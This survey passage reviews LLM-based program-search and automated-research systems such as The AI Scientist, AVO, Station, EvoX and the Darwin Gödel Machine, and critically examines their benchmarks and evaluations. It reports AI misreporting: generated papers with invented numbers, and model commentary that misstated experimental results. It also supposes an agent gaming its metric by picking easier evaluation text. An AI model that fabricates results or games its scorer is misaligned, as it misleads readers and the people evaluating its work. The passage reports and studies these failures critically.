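TTT-Discover combines PUCT with reinforcement learning, so the model's weights change during the search, as they can in ThetaEvolve. At each of 50 steps, the harness picks eight parents and the model makes 64 proposals from each. The 512 scores then serve as rewards for updating the weights. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

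Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong aim for a search that needs one excellent program. TTT-Discover maximises

```
log E[exp(β · reward)]
```

where E is the average over the model's proposals. The larger β is, the more the best proposals dominate. Suppose that one version of the model makes four proposals that score 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another makes four that all score 4. The second version has the better average, 4 against 3. With β = 1, however, the formula gives about 7.6 for the first and 4 for the second. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant β that worked well on every task, so the system adjusts it during the run.

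Their ablations separate the effect of training from that of reusing earlier programs. The task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Model's weights | Choice of parent | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Trained | Best program, with random choices (ε = 0.1) | 1,329 |
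| Trained | No reuse of earlier programs | 5,274 |
| Frozen | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Frozen | No reuse of earlier programs | 5,352 |

Training cut kernel running time by more than 40 per cent when the model could build on earlier kernels, but by almost nothing when every proposal started from scratch. PUCT and the simpler rule differ by only about 9 per cent. Each figure comes from the best kernel in a single run, so that difference could easily be due to chance, while the effect of reuse is probably too large to be explained that way.

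Training a large model is expensive, and makers of the strongest models don't usually let customers change the weights. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a search that avoids both problems by training only a small model, Qwen3-8B. The small model writes advice, and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, turns it into code.

### AVO: an agent in place of a single call

In the systems above, the model usually answers a prompt once. It can't run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake before the evaluator scores it. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, replaced the single call with a full coding agent. In the notation of the basic loop, the change is

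```
before:  candidate = model(build(task, parent, examples))
AVO:     candidate = agent(archive, documents, f)
```

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, chooses which earlier versions to study. It can read hardware manuals and the source code of existing kernels, and it can edit, compile, test and debug as often as necessary before it submits a version. AVO accepts the version only if it produces correct output and runs at least as fast as the best version so far. When a supervising mechanism detects that the agent has stalled or is repeating itself, it reviews the run and suggests new directions.

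This rule is nearly as greedy as autoresearch's, and the main experiments followed a single line of versions, not a population. But the agent can escape the dead end in the neural-network example. It can raise the learning rate, add a layer even though the score fell, and submit only the version that scores 72.

Chen and colleagues used AVO to speed up attention, the central operation of most language models, on NVIDIA's B200 chip. They compared its kernels with NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, and with the leading open-source kernel, FlashAttention-4. Experts had spent months tuning both for this generation of chips. Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and submitted 40 versions. On causal attention, where each token can draw only on earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5 per cent faster than cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that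 restriction, it was about 2 per cent faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on short texts was within measurement noise.

The largest single improvement came in version 20. An attention kernel keeps a running total, which it sometimes has to rescale. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check forced parallel threads to wait for one another. Version 20 always multiplied the total, using a factor of 1 when no rescaling was needed. This made the kernel 8.1 per cent faster on non-causal attention and 1.6 per cent faster on causal attention.

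These gains were measured on the same eight combinations of text length, batch size and masking that the agent had optimized for. Chen and colleagues also tested the kernel on 80 combinations, 72 of which the agent had not used in its search. Of the 80, the kernel was faster than cuDNN on 68 and faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74, by averages of 10 and 3 per cent. The speed-up therefore extends well beyond the original eight combinations, although the older kernels would be better for the remaining ones. In another 30 minutes, the agent adapted the kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory, and beat cuDNN by up to 7.0 per cent and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3 per cent.

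Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the evolutionary kernel system K-Search on three other tasks. Each system had about 11 hours per task on one H100 chip. AVO's kernels were 22 to 39 per cent faster than those of K-Search, the strongest rival. But AVO beat the expert-written reference on only 60 per cent of the test workloads in one task and 10.5 per cent in another.

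The researchers credit AVO's lead to its use of an agent. But their comparison equalised only hours, not tokens or money, and another of their experiments suggests the lead may depend on the supervisor. On the task where AVO led K-Search by 33 per cent, they ran AVO for 24 hours with and without supervision. The best kernel took 18.4 microseconds with supervision and 34.6 without. If the shorter runs used in the comparison depended on supervision to the same degree, an unsupervised agent would have lost to K-Search. Removing the manuals and example kernels made the result only 2.4 per cent slower.

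Populations still helped in a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, who ran eight agents for 32 hours, either in isolation or exchanging kernels every four hours. On three tasks, the best kernel from the agents that shared was 4.0 to 12.6 per cent faster than the best from the isolated agents.

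## Pipelines that run from research idea to written paper

In code-search systems, a person decides what to improve and how to measure it. Besides searching, an automated discovery pipeline picks a research question, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a paper. Some of these steps still produce scores, such as the accuracy of a trained classifier. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment answered it or whether the paper describes the experiment correctly, so no single scoring function f can evaluate everything the pipeline produces.

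### The AI Scientist

The best-known pipeline is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. The older mode needs a person to supply a template, which is working code that reproduces a simple training run. The newer, template-free mode writes code from scratch.

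In both modes, a language model first builds an archive of research ideas in a field the user names. Each idea has a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The system then queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

Next, the system runs experiments. With a template, it runs up to five in sequence, with a two-hour limit on each and up to four attempts to repair code that crashes. Without a template, it runs a tree search in which each node is one experiment script with its results. The search has four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and running ablations.

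To make a node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and code, and the harness runs the code. If the code crashes, the node is marked as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the charts, and a missing legend or misleading plot also gets the node marked as buggy. With a preset probability, the harness picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it extends the working node that GPT-4o rates most promising based on the measured results, training curves and plots. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the node from which the next stage starts. AlphaEvolve normally selects by measured scores, while here those scores are only one input to a model's choice.

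The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, running up to 20 rounds of literature search to find works to cite. An Automated Reviewer grades the result. A template-free paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

Yamada and colleagues print records from one template-free run. It tested whether penalizing image classifiers for sensitivity to misleading cues, such as color, would stop them from relying on those cues. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images the classifier handles worst. In the second stage, the penalty raised it from 94.4 to 95.4 per cent on colored digits but lowered it from 31.5 to 31.1 per cent on colored pictures of clothing. In the third stage, every version scored 100 per cent on both datasets, even without the penalty, so the datasets could no longer distinguish the methods.

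On a third dataset, of small photographs, the "multi-scale" version of the penalty clearly did harm. Worst-group accuracy was 80.9 per cent with no penalty and 71.1 per cent with this version, and the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy grew from 10.3 to 15.6 percentage points. Yet the automatic commentary on the charts describes the multi-scale version as slightly better than the others, with a smaller gap. The code had measured the results correctly, and the error was in the model-written commentary. If that commentary reached the finished paper, a reader without the data could not detect the error.

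### Three papers at a workshop

The team tested the template-free mode on human reviewers by submitting three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are side events with a lower bar for acceptance. This one, which collects negative results, accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they assessed came from an AI system, but not which ones.

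Only one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45 per cent of submissions. The team withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, and the organizers told them that the workshop would very likely have accepted it. The team judged that one of the papers was good enough for a workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference.

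People chose the papers but did not edit them. The team filtered the output by hand at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and Hu, 2025), an earlier account of the same system, credits team members with reading many generated papers to make the selection.

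The 2026 paper defends the filtering by arguing that the system would have produced the same three papers without it, but among others and at greater total cost. This is a good answer to doubts that the system wrote the papers, but it doesn't show how often an unselected paper would pass. That rate matters more to someone deciding whether to read the system's output.

One pass out of three papers is also weak evidence of their quality. If each paper had the workshop's average 70 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), so the result doesn't show that the papers were better than the average submission. It doesn't show that they were worse either, because one or none would pass about 22 per cent of the time.

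### An outside test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, installed the template version and gave it their own topic, saving energy in recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). They had to write the experiment code in a special format and supply two example ideas, though they had assumed that a prompt would be enough. The system, running on a GPT-4o model from May 2024, added ten more ideas.

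Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but made little sense, including one that was meant to save energy but used more computing, with better reported accuracy. The system made only small changes to its code, adding an average of 8 per cent more characters per iteration. Its reliance on keyword searches also led it to label established techniques as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on a few examples at a time.

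The papers cited a median of five works, and only 5 of 34 citations were from 2020 or later. Some papers had missing figures or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here", and several contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human work. Twelve experiments on one topic are too few to establish a failure rate, but inventing results would be a serious fault at almost any rate.

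The template-free mode deals with several of these problems. It needs no code from the user, can return to a failed experiment many times, and repeats experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. It also uses stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and critique code. Yamada and colleagues still list underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among its common failures.

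### What the Automated Reviewer measures

The Automated Reviewer uses the language model o4-mini to review the finished PDF under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. It writes five separate reviews with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. Another model call, acting as the official who settles disagreements between reviewers, turns these into an accept or reject verdict, which is in effect a prediction of a conference's decision.

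Yamada and colleagues compared these verdicts with ICLR's real decisions. Because the model's training data might have included older decisions, they tested papers from 2025 separately. As a human baseline, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers that the conference rejected | Rejected papers that the conference accepted |
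|---|---|---|---|
| Human, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on papers that the conference accepted and one on papers it rejected. For the 2025 papers, these rates are 83 and 48 per cent, which average about 66, compared with 50 for guessing. The paper describes the reviewer as comparable to humans, and on this measure it is, although the reviewer's score and the human score come from different conferences with different submissions.

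But the human committees rejected about half of the good papers (counting a paper as good if the other committee accepted it), while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the worse fault in a filter for a machine that can produce papers in bulk. If 10 papers in 100 deserve acceptance, the Automated Reviewer, at the 2025 rates, accepts about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15 per cent of the papers it accepts deserve it. At the human rates, a committee would accept about 5 of the deserving papers and 15 of the others, which raises the share to 24 per cent.

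Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Papers score higher when the underlying model is newer and when the tree search includes more experiments. The trend is statistically clear, but newer models may also write more convincingly, and a reviewer that sees only the PDF can't fully separate better research from better prose. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) uses several models to review the output of four such systems, which makes the result less dependent on any one model's judgments. However, agreement between reviewers does not confirm that an experiment took place as described.

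A model's opinion of a text is weaker evidence than the score of a program that has been run. The evaluator in the two-circle example could reject a reported sum of radii because it measured the overlap itself. A reviewer with only the paper can notice that a number is implausible or contradicts another, but it can't measure anything, so a plausible invention, like those that Beel and colleagues found, can pass. The experiments may be sound programs with repeatable results, but usually no one checks whether they test the stated idea or whether the text reports them correctly.

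### Google's ERA

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) does some of the research work of these pipelines, but it is guided by a numerical score and produces a program rather than a paper. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025). They built it for scientific problems where the quality of software can be measured, for example by the error of a forecast. A language model rewrites the program, and a tree search decides which version to extend. ERA also takes research ideas from outside sources and tries to combine them, and Aygün and colleagues link its expert-level results to this ability. People still choose the problem and the measure.

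In biology, the task was to merge single-cell measurements from different laboratories without erasing real differences between the cells. ERA produced 40 methods that beat the best human-made method on a public leaderboard. Many of them combined published methods, so they are not 40 independent ideas. In epidemiology, 14 of ERA's models predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the official ensemble, which pools the forecasts of many teams. Other tasks included analyzing satellite images and predicting neural activity in zebrafish.

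The numerical integration test was clean. The team held back 19 difficult integrals from the search, all with known answers and all ones on which a standard routine fails, and ERA's program solved 17 of them. The COVID-19 comparison is weaker evidence because ERA's developers worked after the season they were predicting, while the rival teams had submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Carefully splitting the data by date can keep later figures out of a model, but it can't fully reproduce the conditions of a live forecast.

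### Station

In Station, several agents running on models from different companies share a research goal, with no coordinator and no fixed sequence of steps. At each time step, or "tick", every agent receives new information and acts. Agents choose their own directions, run experiments, send messages and publish papers in an internal library for the others to build on. According to a passage reproduced on Hacker News, they also get holidays, during which they put their work aside and receive random prompts.

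Wesley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, report on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. Station obtained new results on five problems:

- a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction;
- new exact arrangements of 604 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve's white paper had reached 593;
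- a record for a version of the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little area a needle needs to point in every direction;
- a record for the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns functions and their Fourier transforms;
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem.

The last problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. AlphaEvolve had looked for good splits, which a program can score. A lower bound applies to every possible split, so it needs a proof, and so does an infinite family. Station's agents wrote theorems as well as constructions, so they went beyond what a loop that only maximizes a score can produce. The team released the proofs, the checking code and the agents' complete dialogues. Blanco (2026) reports in *Descubrimiento matemático autónomo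 con agentes IA* that Station matched the best known result on many of the remaining problems.

Most of those problems still came with a measure of progress. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents no such measure. They provided the question and experimental setup from each of three recent papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation, but withheld the findings. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items, and they scored each system by the share of items that its final report stated and supported with evidence. For comparison, they ran Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates to others, and The AI Scientist-v2 with three 2026 models.

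| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

For this test, Du and Chung had added a supervising agent that keeps the others to their chosen directions, and regular pauses in which agents reassess their work. Without these additions, Station's result on the first question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, still far above its rivals. The models may have seen some of the original papers in training, but The AI Scientist-v2 used the same three models and found much less, so memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's lead. Du and Chung develop Station and also set up the rival systems,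 though they matched the total time spent on experiments.

A language model, GPT-5.5, graded these reports too. But its task was narrower than the Automated Reviewer's, because it checked each report for specific findings from a list fixed in advance. Experts who did not know which system had written a report largely agreed with its judgments. However, this method gives no credit for a true and interesting discovery that is missing from the original paper, so Du and Chung also ran two projects with no paper to match and judged the findings by hand. Some of these findings closely matched results that human researchers published after the models' training data ended.

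On the planning question, Station's agents usually found where the network represents its future moves. They had more trouble using those representations to change the network's behavior, and they missed the original paper's finding that the network plans forwards from its current position and backwards from the goal. Du and Chung found that the agents also spent a lot of effort on directions that human researchers would consider uninteresting.

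## Search scope: what the system may change and what stays fixed

Station's agents could write proofs, while AlphaEvolve may change only marked code. The two differ in search scope, the set of things that a system is able and allowed to change. Let X be the set of candidates that a system can produce and its evaluator will accept. If a wider set X′ contains all of X, then

```
max of f over X  ≤  max of f over X′
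```

Widening the scope never lowers the best possible score, but it can lower the best score the search finds, because the same budget has to cover more possibilities.

The systems spread over seven levels, each wider than the one before:

| Level | What the system may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Listed settings | Values of settings that a person has listed | Hyperparameter tuning |
| One function | The body of one function in a fixed skeleton | FunSearch |
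| One file | Anything in the file | autoresearch |
| Repository | Any file in a codebase | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Search procedure | The rules for choosing parents and building prompts | EvoX |
| Formulation | How a candidate represents a solution, and which solutions it can represent | The AI Scientist |
| Evaluator | How the score follows from the candidate | The AI Scientist |

A system that reaches one level doesn't always include every level below it. EvoX can rewrite its rule for choosing parents even when the candidate is a single short program. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite a whole repository but not its rule for choosing parents. AlphaEvolve's level depends on whether the user marks one function or several files for the system to change. The AI Scientist reaches the last two levels because it designs its own experiments and writes the code that measures the results.

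### Rewriting the problem

Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the formulation matters on the uncertainty inequality, one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Take a function f that is symmetric around zero, and let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f never goes negative. Let f̂ be the Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a mix of frequencies. If neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, then

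```
A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C
```

for some positive constant C. Every suitable function puts an upper limit on C, so the task is to find one that makes the product small.

The usual formulation considers only functions of the form

```
f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²)
```

where the Hs are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, taken at √(2π)·x. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, which reduces the product to A(f)². A candidate program supplies three coefficients, and the condition f(0) = 0 determines the fourth. Multiplying all four by the same positive number doesn't change where f is negative, so only two independent numbers remain. However sophisticated the program is, its output comes down to a point in a plane.

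Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this formulation. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines from Gideoni and colleagues improved that to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formulation by hand. They rescaled the polynomials, whose large leading coefficients caused numerical errors at high orders, and allowed eight terms instead of four. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. On these rounded figures, the rewrite improved the result about twenty times as much as searching the old formulation had.

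They also narrowed the scope of three other problems. In the 26-circle task, they capped the radii at 0.1, although good packings use radii up to about 0.13, and all three methods stopped at 2.514. In Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, they allowed only functions with ten steps, and all three methods reached 0.3824, worse than the best known 0.3809 (lower is better). The same limit kept scores on another inequality to 0.867 or 0.868, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.896.

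Different methods reached almost the same score, which suggests that the formulation limited them all. This is more informative than the lack of a better maximum in the smaller set, which was to be expected. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, however, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres and the other methods found at most 438, so the limit there was the search or its budget.

The researchers had to change the evaluator to change the formulation. That was legitimate because the inequality stayed the same. Any function that meets the conditions gives a bound on C, whichever formulation it comes from, so 0.3482 and 0.3521 are comparable. Autoresearch has no such outside standard, so if its agent could choose the text on which it measures val_bpb, a lower score might only mean that the agent had chosen easier text.

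### Fourteen settings against a whole file

A wider scope also helps only if the search can use it. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared free editing of autoresearch's `train.py` with tuning 14 settings in the same file. A script selected the settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran each method three times. Four methods were classical tuning algorithms, four relied on a language model, and one was a hybrid. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and the team repeated some methods with Claude Opus 4.6.

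The two most important classical algorithms learn from earlier trials in different ways:

- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides the trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value is in both groups, then tries values that are common in the good group and rare in the other.
- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws new settings from a bell-shaped cloud around its current best guess. It moves the centre of the cloud towards the better trials and stretches the cloud in the directions that have worked.

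The hybrid, Centaur, runs CMA-ES but consults a language model in 30 per cent of trials. The model receives the centre and shape of the distribution that CMA-ES samples from, the recent results and the algorithm's suggestion, which it can override. All methods started from about 0.991 validation bits per byte (val_bpb), where lower is better.

| Method | May change | Mean best val_bpb | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
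|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | `train.py` | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen editing code | `train.py` | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
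| Qwen choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The difference between Opus 4.6 with free editing and TPE is 0.0002, far less than the variation between runs. It's therefore fairer to call the two level than to conclude, as Ferreira and colleagues do, that Opus still falls short. Centaur leads both by a larger margin, but each method had only three runs.

Free editing can in principle do at least as well as tuning, since an edit can also change any of the 14 settings, but it didn't show an advantage within 24 hours. The test may understate its potential, because the model had to return a complete new `train.py` in one reply, while Karpathy's setup uses a coding agent that can run and debug its work. Models newer than Opus 4.6 have also been released, and free editing depends heavily on the model. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9910, which is almost no improvement.

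One of Centaur's trials illustrates what the language model contributes. CMA-ES, which treats batch sizes only as numbers, had proposed 61 and 133,143. The model changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a form of attention that needs less compute. This trial set a new best score for that run. But when Centaur used Qwen in 80 per cent of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

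### The scope that a search uses

The system in the last row of the table hardly used its scope. Qwen and random choice could both select any values for the 14 settings, but Qwen stayed close to one configuration and performed worse. With each numerical range scaled to length 1, the average standard deviation was 0.035 for Qwen's choices and 0.273 for random ones.

Searches that may rewrite whole programs also make many small changes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX in a dataset called EvoTrace. Each run had 100 iterations, on one of six mathematical tasks or ten programming-contest problems. A language model then sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types:

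| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers and leaves the algorithm alone |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component next to the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a mistake |
| Pruning | Removes a part |
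| Refactor | Rearranges code without changing its behavior |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of a higher score were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library as for other edits. The ratio was 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. The library figure is the least reliable of the three because it comes from 104 edits, and the library label was the only one that failed a check in which a person relabelled a sample of 200 edits. Two-thirds of all edits also have more than one label. In one example, the edit that imported a library also replaced the entire algorithm, so the library may not explain the improvement.

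The typical winning program was only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contest problems. The other iterations were on branches that didn't lead to the winner.

Some of the effort also goes into restoring deleted code. In the median run, about 30 per cent of added lines restored something that the same line of descent had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. In one run, the search replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old line within five iterations, then deleted it and restored it again. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as byte-identical, but their appendix says that the 30 per cent also includes lines with different numbers, comments and blank space. The share of exact repeats is therefore probably lower. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, which is unsurprising because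 the number of deleted lines that a new line can match only grows.

Even when the permitted scope is the same, how the model writes its edits affects the scope it uses. On one contest problem, deleted lines brought back with new numbers made up 20 per cent of the lines DeepSeek's reasoning model changed when it wrote patches, but only 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program.

### The tuning gap

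To find out how much of a run's gain tuning could replace, Pelleriti and colleagues split a program p into a structure s and a list of adjustable numbers θ, so that p = s(θ). For a program with structure s₀, they define

```
tuning ceiling:  f*_BO(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ))
tuning gap:      Δ(s₀) = f*_evo − f*_BO(s₀)
```

where f*_evo is the best score of the whole run. A large positive gap means that the run found a structure that no tuning of s₀ could match. If the gap is zero or negative, someone could have stopped at s₀, tuned its numbers and done at least as well.

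The researchers took intermediate programs from runs on mathematical problems and asked a language model which constants to tune and over what ranges. They then tuned the constants with Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next values to try using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far. Each program got 24 evaluations, the first eight with random values. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. The team compared the tuned program with the run's final best in 15 cases, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13. The largest difference was on a problem about spreading points out in a triangle, where the full run reached 0.521 and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

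Since 24 evaluations may miss the best values, the true ceilings can only be higher and the true gaps smaller. But s₀, which was never the starting program, already contained whatever structure the first part of the run had found. The experiment therefore shows that tuning with few evaluations can often replace the later part of a mathematical search, but not that it could replace the whole search.

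### EvoX: a search that changes its own rules

EvoX makes the search procedure part of what evolves. Its selection rule is a piece of Python code that picks the parent, the example programs and the kind of edit to request, which can be a small refinement, a large structural change or anything at all. The harness uses each rule for a window of W proposals, normally a tenth of the budget, and then computes

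```
J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W
```

from the best scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains made from an already high score. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, GPT-5 writes a new rule, using statistics on the current programs and the records of earlier rules. The archive of programs carries over. The rule can read the scores but not change them, and the evaluator, the budget and the formula for J stay fixed.

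Liu and colleagues describe one run of EvoX on a signal-processing task, where a program has to remove noise from a changing signal without smoothing away real changes or reacting too late. EvoX started by choosing parent programs at random, then switched to refining the single best program, which didn't help because that program was still a simple moving average. The next rule paired programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a fast one, and the score rose by 0.119. A rule that favored neglected parents and large changes added 0.056, and small refinements at the end added 0.022. The final score of 0.743 was 34 per cent higher than the score of a search that chose at random throughout.

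Across 172 programming problems, EvoX's median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three rival systems. On 14 other tasks, Liu and colleagues also report results for random selection. This is the fairest test of rewriting the selection rule, because EvoX itself starts with random selection. EvoX had the better average on 13 of the 14 tasks with each of the two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but several margins are tiny and each average covers only three runs. Random selection did better on a database task with Gemini (0.738 against 0.728) and on a data-transfer task with GPT-5. Rewriting the rule seems to matter a lot for some problems, such as signal processing, and very little for others.

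### Agents that edit their own code

The Gödel machine (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can produce such proofs for real AI agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. At each step, the harness picks an agent from an archive of stored agents, favoring those that have high scores and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The harness tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

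After 80 steps, the agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had added finer editing tools to its own code, along with a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to choose the best. Both gains were smaller in a version where the original agent made all the modifications, and in one with no archive.

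The search chose its winners by their scores on the benchmark tasks, so some of the gain may be specific to those tasks. The score reached 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but was 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Testing an agent on a different benchmark is a stricter test. The agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's share, but the agent from the Polyglot search raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. The new code also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of a 200-task sample, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent.

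The archive, the rule for choosing parents and the language model inside the agent all stayed fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors that change other parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by all their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming gets better at improving itself, because its own code is a program. This assumption fails for an agent whose task is, for example, writing poetry. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the earlier system had kept partly fixed. In five runs, the median accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The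 starting score is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The wider scope brought no advantage on Polyglot, where the new system reached 26.7 per cent and the old one 30.7.

They also directly tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They froze an agent's improvement procedure, gave it 50 attempts at the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured how much the best result improved. Procedures from the earlier system produced almost no improvement, while those from the new one produced large gains. The starting agent again scored 0 because of its output format, so part of what carried over may have been an ability to notice and fix such failures.

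### Can a search be open-ended because programs can express anything?

Python is Turing-complete, so a Python program can carry out any computation that a computer can. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives the Darwin Gödel Machine "the potential to build any computable machine". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) goes further and describes systems with editable improvement procedures as "fully open-ended".

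Almost any code generator would pass this test. Even a program that types random characters could produce every possible Python program given enough time, but it would probably discover little. A search's results depend on which programs the model is likely to propose within the budget, and EvoTrace suggests that a good share of those proposals only change numbers.

The evaluator further limits the search. In the uncertainty problem, the model could write any program, but the evaluator accepted only three coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues call this a "confined" form of open-endedness, because current systems leave fixed the parts that matter most for better results.

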